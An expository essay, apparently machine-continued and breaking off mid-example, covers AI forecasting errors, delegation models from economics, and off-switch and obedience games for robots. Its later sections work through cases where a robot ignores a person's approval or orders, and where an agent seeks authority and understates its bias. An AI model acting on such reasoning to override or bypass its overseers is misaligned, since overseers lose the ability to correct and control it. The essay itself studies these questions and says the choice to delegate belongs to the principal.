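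That four-year shift may mean little. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The wording of a question can matter far more. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

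None of this comes close to explaining a 28-year gap. Still, the Millennium Prize question was one of many, and it attracts attention now because the event came so early. The 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, from writing high school essays to folding laundry. A writer who checked the answers after ChatGPT's release, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, found it hard to conclude they were anything other than "just right". Researchers can date most milestones reasonably well and still miss one badly.

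In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help people solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They thought an early result was more likely than the researchers in the 2024 survey did, but their question set an easier standard because it also counted substantial help from AI.

### How forecasters came to split the difference

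In October 2026, Todd compared many of these forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (the latest rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, when the companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

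Todd's main explanation is that there was no way to tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the older one. Suppose some ability used to double every eight months and has lately doubled every four. Over the next 16 months, the old trend would multiply it by four and the new one by 16. A forecaster who can't decide might predict eight, and would be wrong by a factor of two whichever trend holds.

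This helps explain why so many competent people erred in the same direction. A thousand forecasters who see the same two trends and all say eight will all be too low if the faster trend continues. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all settled the same unresolved question in the same way. If the older trend had returned, they would all have been too high, and critics would have accused them of believing the hype.

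Todd also admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one rising from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Forecasters who add percentage points in this way will guess too low whenever progress is proportional, even if they know the latest models well. He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

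Todd's choice of questions limits how far his result applies. He made only five formal forecasts of his own, of which two were much too low and three were still within his ranges. He wrote mainly about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where progress had been fast, and several of his questions would rise together if AI improved quickly. The date of his review can also inflate the number of underestimates he found. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by April, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over, so anyone who scores such forecasts in October will find the underestimates first. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. The timing doesn't explain the gap between 32% and 94% on FrontierMath, however.

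### A group that did well on benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of them had heard about the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of the AI Digest, a website about AI. They were largely junior people with some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were as follows:

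| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
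| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it on the benchmarks, which is fairly good calibration, but only 58% did on revenue.

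Up-to-date information seems to have improved forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, whose reported score of about 24% on FrontierMath was far above the previous record of 2%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of the year was about 30% below the eventual result. After it, the median rose within weeks to about 10% above. Todd's later FrontierMath forecast was eight points lower than these forecasters', even though it was for a date a year further off. So even in 2025, forecasters often, but not always, underestimated progress on this benchmark.

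The revenue forecasts were based partly on outdated information. The survey form gave the companies' annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI was from August 2024, and by December the correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, so the old figure lowered their forecasts. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue rose almost fivefold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

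### Too optimistic about hydrogen

Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in two important climate technologies, which suggests that they did not underestimate AI progress simply because they failed to imagine technological change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

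The domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may generally be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate. The tournament covered too few fields to test this explanation, but it means the AI experts' greater accuracy may not have come from understanding AI better. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

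Forecasters also did well on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them at the time, says they were right. As in Tetlock's 25-year study, the people who expected little change did better. The AI Digest's respondents, however, greatly overestimated how many Americans would be worried about technology. An evaluator who underestimated what AI could do in 2026 may still have had a good sense of how slowly businesses, labour markets and voters would react.

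### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. If the best forecasters over three years also tended to agree about the risk of human extinction, that would be a reason to take their view more seriously. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk than the least accurate quarter.

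The tournament couldn't test whether skill at short-run forecasts carries over to long-run ones, because nobody yet knows which long-run forecasts are right. On many of the short-run questions, people who disagreed strongly about extinction had also given similar answers, so no outcome could have favoured one side. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

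Epoch AI's data show a similar pattern over a shorter period. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate about the 2025 benchmarks than those who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference. Good recent forecasts give a developer some reason to put more weight on an evaluator's judgment about next year's benchmarks, but hardly any reason to do so on whether AI threatens humanity.

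Even over the short run, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, though they easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. The medians of everyone's forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their strong performance was also measured across all the questions, not on AI specifically. To apply the trend rule to AI in early 2025, a forecaster would first have had to decide which trend to extend.

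### What a correction would have to allow for

In forecasts made since 2022, several separate groups underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, and they often erred together. A developer with predictions about AI capabilities from those years therefore has reason to adjust them upwards, but not to do the same with forecasts about hydrogen or to treat the forecasters as poor judges of the future in general.

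A median also hides large differences between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. A developer who raised every forecast by the same amount would push some of the most accurate ones too high.

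Forecasters who expect very fast AI progress can either overestimate or underestimate it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes an unusually rapid rise of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, found that the measurable quantities had advanced at only about 65% of the pace it described for 2025. They later raised this to about 75%. But in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on that estimate, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's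 estimate, everyone in the group expected it in 2027.

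## When a less informed principal should delegate

An evaluator who knows that her forecasts about AI have been too low, and that an AI system has newer information than she does, has to decide how much to leave to the system. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s as the delegation problem. A principal has the right to make a decision, while an agent knows more about it but wants a slightly different result. The agent could be a financial adviser, a government department or an AI system. Delegating uses more of the agent's knowledge, but it leads to a decision that suits the agent better than it suits the principal.

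### Four ways to make one decision

Much of this literature uses a simple model, which *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies to investors and their advisers. The right action is a number x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For an investor, x might be the share of her savings to put into a fund. Only the agent sees x. If the action taken is a, the principal loses (a − x)² and the agent loses (a − x − b)², where b is the agent's bias. An adviser who earns commission might always want clients to invest ten percentage points too much, which makes b equal to 0.1.

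If the principal decides alone, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is the variance of x, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The principal could ask the agent for advice before deciding. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much of it she could believe. If she took every report literally, an agent that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the agent would add 0.2, and so on, so no exact report is credible, but a vague one can be. With b = 0.1, the most the agent can credibly tell her is whether x is below or above 0.3. She then chooses the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower action and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. The principal's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

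If she delegates fully, the agent always chooses x + 0.1, and she loses 0.1² = 0.010 every time. She does better still by letting the agent choose any action up to a cap of 1 − b, here 0.9, which brings her loss down to about 0.0087. The ranking depends on the size of the bias:

| Principal's average loss | b = 0.02 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
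| She takes advice, then decides | 0.0065 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| The agent decides | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| The agent decides, up to 1 − b | 0.0004 | 0.0087 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

In this model, delegating is better than asking for advice whenever the agent's advice would be at all credible. A small bias does the principal little harm if the agent makes the decision, but she loses a lot of information if the agent has to persuade her instead. Advice becomes worthless once the bias, b, reaches 0.25, but full delegation remains better than deciding alone until b reaches about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal prefers delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

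### How staleness changes the comparison

Real principals usually know something about x. Suppose the principal's best estimate is right on average and her errors have variance v. She loses v on average if she decides alone and b² if she delegates, whatever the distribution of x, so full delegation is better when

b² < v.

A principal whose typical error is 0.08 has an error variance, v, of 0.0064. If the agent's bias, b, is 0.1, she should keep the decision, because b² is 0.01, which is larger than v. But if x drifts by a random step of typical size 0.03 each year and she learns nothing new, the variance of her error grows by 0.0009 a year and reaches 0.01 after four years. After that she would do better to delegate, though neither her reasoning nor the agent's bias has changed.

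A break can have the same effect immediately. If x has jumped by 0.2 with probability s, and is equally likely to have gone up or down, the variance of her error becomes 0.0064 + 0.04s. A 9% chance of such a jump is enough to mean she should delegate. If she knew the direction, she could correct her estimate and keep the decision. This matters for forecasts of AI capabilities, where the errors since 2022 have mostly been in the same direction.

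The rule's weak point is that the principal has to know the variance, v. A principal whose knowledge has gone stale will tend to use the lower variance she remembers from earlier years, and so will keep decisions she ought to delegate.

The agent's knowledge may be out of date too. Ottaviani considers an agent that sees x with probability t and otherwise sees a random number that looks the same. The principal's loss from delegating is (1 − t²)/12 + b². In the original example, where she knows nothing about x, an agent with a bias of 0.1 is worth delegating to only if t is above 0.35. More generally, delegating is worthwhile only if b² is smaller than the principal's error variance minus the agent's. An AI system trained on the evaluator's stale labels would make much the same errors as she does, so even a small bias would be a reason not to delegate to it.

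### Limited discretion

Bengt Holmström showed in 1977 that a principal who can't pay the agent according to its choices does best to let it choose from a set of permitted actions. In the example, a cap of 0.9 affects the agent only when x is above 0.8. In those cases x averages 0.9, so the cap is the action the principal would choose if she knew only that x was above 0.8. A lower cap would make too little use of the agent's information, and a higher one would allow too much bias.

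The best set does not always have such a simple shape. In *Optimal Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek found that it is a single interval if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Limits of this kind also fail completely against some agents. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state. An adviser who always wants the largest possible investment will always choose the cap, so the principal learns nothing from the choice.

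Legislatures face this problem whenever they write a law on a technical subject. They can spell out the details themselves or leave them to an agency that knows more but may have other aims. A bill that authorises spending up to a limit works much like Holmström's cap. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared major US laws from 1947 to 1992 in *Delegating Powers* (1999). Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party, and it delegated more in fields where policy was technically complex. The inequality b² < v predicts both patterns.

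In *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz found that many results from such models depend on the assumption that every policy is equally uncertain. A legislature that knows quite well what its existing policy does, and is ignorant only about the alternatives, can avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping that policy. An evaluator who can decline to act has the same option, so her ignorance is a weaker reason to delegate than v alone would suggest.

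### What a veto costs

Dessein found that a principal who lets the agent propose an action but keeps the right to reject it is typically worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Many legislatures keep this kind of veto under a closed rule, which lets members approve or reject a committee's bill but not amend it.

The example with b = 0.1 shows how this can happen. Suppose a rejected proposal leads to the principal's own best guess, 0.5. When x is 0.55, the agent wants 0.65. If it proposes 0.65 honestly, the principal can work out that x is 0.55 and will reject the proposal, because 0.5 is closer to x. The agent therefore has a reason to exaggerate. In one equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the agent gets x + 0.1 when x is below 0.4 or above 0.8. When x is between 0.4 and 0.6, it settles for 0.5. When x is between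 0.6 and 0.8, it proposes 0.9. The principal can tell only that x averages 0.7 in such cases, so she has no reason to prefer 0.5. Her average loss is 0.0153, about 50% higher than under full delegation.

When the agent's bias is extreme, the veto is better because the principal can always reject the proposal and get what she would have chosen alone, whereas full delegation puts no limit on her loss.

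Much depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejection led to 0.9 instead of 0.5, the agent could safely propose x + 0.1 whenever x was below 0.8, and the result would otherwise be 0.9. The principal would lose 0.0087, the same as with the cap. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites a general proof that a principal can achieve the best possible outcome with a veto if she chooses the default carefully. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, objects to Dessein's conclusion on other grounds. In Marino's model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the agent from proposing poor projects that the agent would carry out under delegation.

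Evaluators often can only approve or reject, and Garfagnini and colleagues show that this changes how delegation compares with taking advice. If the principal has no information of her own and the agent's bias is small, she follows every recommendation, so the two give the same result. If she has some information, taking advice is better than delegating after she has seen that information, because she can decide for herself when her evidence is strong and otherwise follow the recommendation. Taking advice would therefore suit an evaluator whose knowledge is only partly out of date, provided she can tell which of her evidence is still strong.

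### Formal and real authority

A principal can lose control without ever delegating. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. In their model, both sides try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and then picks her favourite. If she fails, and the agent has succeeded, which happens with probability e, she approves the agent's proposal, because she would risk something worse by choosing at random. If her favourite project is worth B to her and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average, her expected gain before the cost of her own effort is

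E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

Suppose the agent finds the answer 90% of the time. A principal who is informed 80% of the time merely approves the agent's choice in 18% of cases. If her knowledge decays until she is informed only 20% of the time, that rises to 72%. She keeps her formal authority but loses most of her real authority, without anyone having decided on the change.

Overload and urgency also give the agent more control over decisions in practice. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved and then usually have to approve it. They also see a benefit in giving away formal authority, since an agent that nobody can overrule has more reason to gather information.

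Their uninformed principal gives way because she knows that she is uninformed. An evaluator whose knowledge has gone stale may instead believe that she is informed and overrule a better proposal. Staleness can therefore do harm in opposite ways, depending on whether the evaluator has noticed it.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction to companies that buy AI systems for decision support. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still approve every decision. Park adds that the system's developer has already limited, through training, which recommendations it will give. An open-weight model that Park compared before and after such training became much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances called for it. Managers can write better prompts, but they can't reset those limits, so the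 developer has chosen part of what Holmström calls the permitted set.

### When the agent's bias is uncertain

So far the principal has known b exactly, but nobody knows an AI system's bias exactly. Under full delegation her expected loss is the average of b², and squaring gives a lot of weight to unlikely but large biases. Suppose b has a 90% chance of being 0.05 and a 10% chance of being 0.5. The average bias is 0.095, and if she squared that, she would estimate her expected loss at about 0.009. It is actually about 0.027, roughly three times as much, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely case.

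Uncertainty about the direction of the bias can also make asking for advice better than delegating. Ottaviani considers an agent that is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. When it recommends 0.6, x is either 0.5 or 0.7, so the principal's best choice is 0.6. Since she will follow the recommendation, the agent has no reason to exaggerate it. She departs from it only near the ends of the scale, where she never chooses below 0.1 or above 0.9. Her average loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.010 under full delegation. Rush, Smirnov and Wait likewise found in *Communication Breakdown* (2010) that a principal who is unsure of an expert's bias may do best to keep control and ask for advice.

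*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on a related case, run at the University of Amsterdam with 466 participants. A manager and a worker had to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B gave each of them 80. The experimenters varied how likely the fourth situation was.

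In one part of the experiment, managers had to delegate but could restrict the worker's options. The table gives the points, calculated from the payoffs, that a manager could expect if the worker was selfish, followed by what managers did in the last ten rounds.

| | Interests agree 75% of the time | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points with A, B and C allowed | 72.5 | 60 | 43 |
| Expected points with A and B allowed | 67.5 | 70 | 73 |
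| Expected points with only A allowed | 50 | 64 | 83 |
| Managers allowed three projects | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Managers allowed two projects | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| Managers allowed one project | 5% | 23% | 42% |

Managers gave workers less freedom as their interests diverged, much as Congress did in Epstein and O'Halloran's account. But when conflict was likely, more than half of the managers still gave the worker more freedom than was good for the managers themselves.

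In another part of the experiment, managers could delegate the decision or keep it after hearing from the worker. They kept it in 63% to 71% of cases. When the only alternative was to delegate without limits, tested at the two lower levels of agreement, managers chose it in only 15% and 6% of cases. Advice worked better than the simplest versions of the theory predicted, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed, though when interests conflicted they disclosed this in at most 12% of cases. Even so, the middle level of agreement was the only one at which managers who took advice did significantly better than those who delegated. The experiment suggests that people are reluctant to delegate unless they can set limits, but it doesn't show that either arrangement is generally better.

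### Losses that nobody can undo

When actions stay between 0 and 1, squared loss never exceeds 1, and an error of 0.1 produces a loss of only 0.01. Suppose that delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.1 also brings a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of 100. The expected loss from delegation rises from 0.01 to 0.11, which is worse than deciding alone with no information. The calculation now depends almost entirely on the probability of the disaster, which is the number the principal is least able to estimate.

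In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose that how much authority an AI system gets should depend on the task. Financial trades and sent emails call for stricter safeguards than draft emails because they can't be undone. The researchers also consider how serious a failure would be and how easily someone can check the result. An evaluator whose judgment is out of date can rely on an AI system's mathematical proof if a program verifies it. She has no such verifier for open-ended research, so she has to trust the system or pay for expensive checks.

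If the principal can take authority back, a bad choice of agent does her less harm. Suppose the earlier agent, with a 10% chance of a bias of 0.5, will make ten decisions. If the principal can never intervene, her expected total loss is about 0.27. If she can instead take over once a bad first decision reveals the large bias, and makes the other nine decisions herself with no information, her expected total loss is about 0.12. The benefit disappears if the first bad decision prevents her from intervening.

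This power also has a drawback, because delegation works in these models only if the principal leaves the agent's choices alone. If an agent with a known bias of 0.1 picks 0.6, the principal can infer that x is 0.5 and will want to change the action. An agent that expects this will exaggerate, which causes the same problems as when the agent only gives advice. Ending the arrangement after evidence of a large bias should do less damage than correcting individual decisions, since it gives a well-aligned agent little reason to hide what it knows.

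### Every decision or a defined class

Philosophers have asked what a principal must believe before she would let an agent make any decision at all on her behalf. In 2021 Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that, if the two share the same values, she must have what they call total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is her own expectation. If she learned only that an AI system expected a benchmark score of at least 80%, her own expectation would have to become at least 80%, and the same would have to hold for every other quantity that could affect a decision.

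*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose values differ from the principal's. To delegate every decision, a principal must expect that she would adopt the agent's preferences between any two acts if she learned what it believes and wants. This amounts to near-perfect alignment. The proof assumes that the set of possible decisions is rich enough and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.

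A weaker condition is enough to justify delegating a narrower class of decisions, as one of their examples shows. A principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. The agent shares her values and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is far too cautious. If the agent says 60%, she is sure it will rain, and if the agent says 40%, she is sure it won't.

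If the price is 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by deciding alone. The agent will buy the ticket only when it puts the chance at 60%, so delegating gains her an expected 0.1 half the time, or 0.05 on average. If the price is 0.3, she would buy the ticket, and so would the agent whether it puts the chance at 40% or 60%. If the price is 0.9, neither would buy. Delegation is never worse for her than deciding alone, and it is better at any price between 0.4 and 0.6.

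Yet she disagrees with the agent about some bets. If she heard it say 60%, she would pay 0.9 for the ticket, and it would refuse. This disagreement matters if the ticket is offered at 0.9 and the sale is cancelled unless the agent says 60%. She would accept that offer and expect to gain 0.05 on average, while the agent would turn it down. So she should delegate all the ordinary bets on rain but not this one, even though the agent's values are the same as hers.

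Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the decisions it has access to. In another example, Alice comes across one of three boxes at random and decides whether to open it. The boxes' contents are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, so her best policy earns 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but may also come across two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, and would earn 1.9 on average. Alice should delegate to him even if he keeps 1 for himself. An AI system that can run thousands of experiments might be worth delegating to for a similar reason, although greater reach can also expose the principal to much worse outcomes than she could have caused herself.

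An evaluator with outdated views on AI could let a system forecast next year's benchmark scores, if it has a better record of predicting them than she does, and still decide herself which research to fund. This division works only if someone can say which questions are delegated and which are not. Because plans depend on forecasts, a system that supplies all the forecasts behind a funding decision may have most of the real authority over it.

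### Whose choice it is

In all of these models, the principal chooses whether to delegate. She compares b² with v, sets the cap or asks for advice, and the agent then acts within her limits. The agent's better information does not give it a right to take a decision. Models in which an AI system decides whether to defer are about a different choice.

The distinction matters in practice because the agent and the principal have different interests in whether she delegates. Under full delegation, the agent always gets the action it wants, so its loss is zero whatever its bias. If its bias is 0.4 and the principal knows nothing about x, delegation would raise her loss from 0.083 to 0.16 and reduce the agent's from 0.243 to zero. An agent that cared only about its own loss would want the decision even when delegation hurts her, so it is a poor judge of whether b² is smaller than v. It would also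 know its bias better than she does and have a reason to understate it.

The person who labels answers for an AI developer is often not the principal. She usually has no formal authority over the system, and her labels are closer to advice the developer asked for. A developer that gives her forecasts less weight is using its own authority to rely on a different adviser. If the system reduced that weight without the developer's consent, it would be taking authority that neither the developer nor the labeler had delegated to it.

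## Whether an AI system may discount its evaluators on its own judgment

Suppose an evaluator rejects an AI system's proposal. The system has good reason to think her knowledge is two years out of date, but it has no instructions on how much weight to give her view. Researchers have studied this situation mostly through a simple game about an off switch, because switching a system off is the most drastic way for a person to disagree with it.

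### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person who can switch off a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to allow it. Its only aim is to satisfy her preferences, but it is unsure what they are.

Say the action is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. She judges the action correctly with probability q. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, she gains 1 when the action is good and she approves it, and loses 1 when it is bad and she approves it by mistake, so waiting is worth

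0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4.

Waiting is therefore better than acting at once only if q is above 0.6. With a perfect judge, waiting is worth 0.6, compared with 0.2 for acting at once. With someone who is right 55% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.15, so the robot serves her better by ignoring her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if the action might be good and might be bad. This is true even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good. For a less reliable person, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

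Δ = σ²·r − |μ|·c.

Here r is how steeply, on average, her chance of approving an action rises with its true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. An evaluator whose judgment has gone stale approves and rejects actions for reasons no longer tied to their true value, which lowers r. If she also overrules the robot more often, c rises. Either change makes waiting less worthwhile. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the child is a very poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

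The paper's model of human error suits a careless person better than one with outdated knowledge. It assumes people seldom make mistakes when the stakes are high. In one version of its formula, the person approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^−U), so she would approve an action worth −1 about 27% of the time but one worth −10 only about once in 22,000. But an evaluator whose outdated knowledge makes her sure that AI systems can't do some dangerous thing may approve it as readily as something harmless. A robot that used the formula would take her approval as near proof that the action wouldn't be disastrous.

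### When the bad outcome is ten times worse

If the bad outcome is instead worth −10 and everything else stays the same, acting at once is worth 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, doing nothing is still worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6q − 4(1 − q) = 4.6q − 4. Waiting is the best choice only if q is above about 0.87. Below that, the robot should do nothing, whatever the person says.

If a person is right 80% of the time, her approval raises the chance that the action is good from 60% to 86%. The remaining 14% chance of losing 10 still makes the action worth −0.57 on average, so the robot should hold back even though she told it to go ahead. If she tells it to stop, the action is worth −7 on average, so the robot should obey. It could justify overriding that order only if she were right less than 13% of the time, because the opposite of what she said would then usually be right.

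So when mistakes are costly, distrust of an approval supports caution. It gives the robot a reason to decline things she would have allowed, and hardly ever a reason to do things she has forbidden. That changes if the robot is also very confident in its own view:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Bad outcome | Value of acting at once | Waiting is best if q is above | Otherwise the robot should |
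|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | act |
| 0.60 | −10 | −3.40 | 0.87 | do nothing |
| 0.95 | −10 | 0.45 | 0.66 | act |
| 0.99 | −10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | act |

In the last row, the robot should ignore someone who is right nine times out of ten. By its own estimate, though, acting at once gains only 0.009 over waiting for her, which would be worth 0.881. If the true probability is 0.6, waiting would have been worth 0.14 and acting is worth −3.4, so acting at once loses about 3.5. A one in 400 chance that the robot's 99% should have been 60% is therefore enough to make waiting the better choice. An overconfident robot, unlike a well-designed one, would not have included that chance in its estimate.

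### Inferring what a person wants

The person makes one decision in the off-switch game, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) she gives a long series of orders, which the robot can follow or not. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot obeys every order. Another uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, and acts on that estimate.

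Suppose someone wants coffee every morning but orders tea by mistake one day in five. An obedient robot serves the wrong drink 20% of the time. A robot that infers her preference will work out within a few weeks that she wants coffee, and will then serve it every day. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible preference-inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to infer what she wants.

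The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of her. Suppose instead that she wants coffee on cold days and tea on hot ones, and one day in five is hot. Her orders look much the same as before. If the robot has no way to represent the weather, it will conclude that the tea was a mistake and serve coffee every day. It will be wrong 20% of the time, whereas the obedient robot is always right. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that the person cared about, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of the features could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than the obedient robot. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward a model of people that is too complex rather than too simple.

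Misjudging how often a person makes mistakes harms some robots' decisions less than others'. The theoretically best robot combines the person's orders with prior beliefs about what people want, so if it overestimates how often she errs, it relies too much on those beliefs. A simpler robot that looks only for the preferences that best explain her orders acts the same way whatever error rate it assumes. It is also at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot that infers her preferences.

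Both robots assume that an evaluator's errors are random around what she really wants, and stale judgment breaks that assumption. If she rejects every forecast of fast AI progress because she thinks it impossible, a robot that assumes random errors will infer that she dislikes such forecasts and will stop making them. But a robot that has learned to suspect outdated beliefs might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sound objection because its model has no feature that represents her reason.

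As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and check how often the person's orders fit a preference it can represent. If too many orders don't fit, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the long run they want robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but until robots' models improve, they want designers to err on the side of obedience.

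### When the system knows something she does not

An out-of-date evaluator often lacks a fact that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In its model, a perfectly rational person and her assistant have the same goals, but each sees only part of the situation.

In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

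| Value of running the code | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

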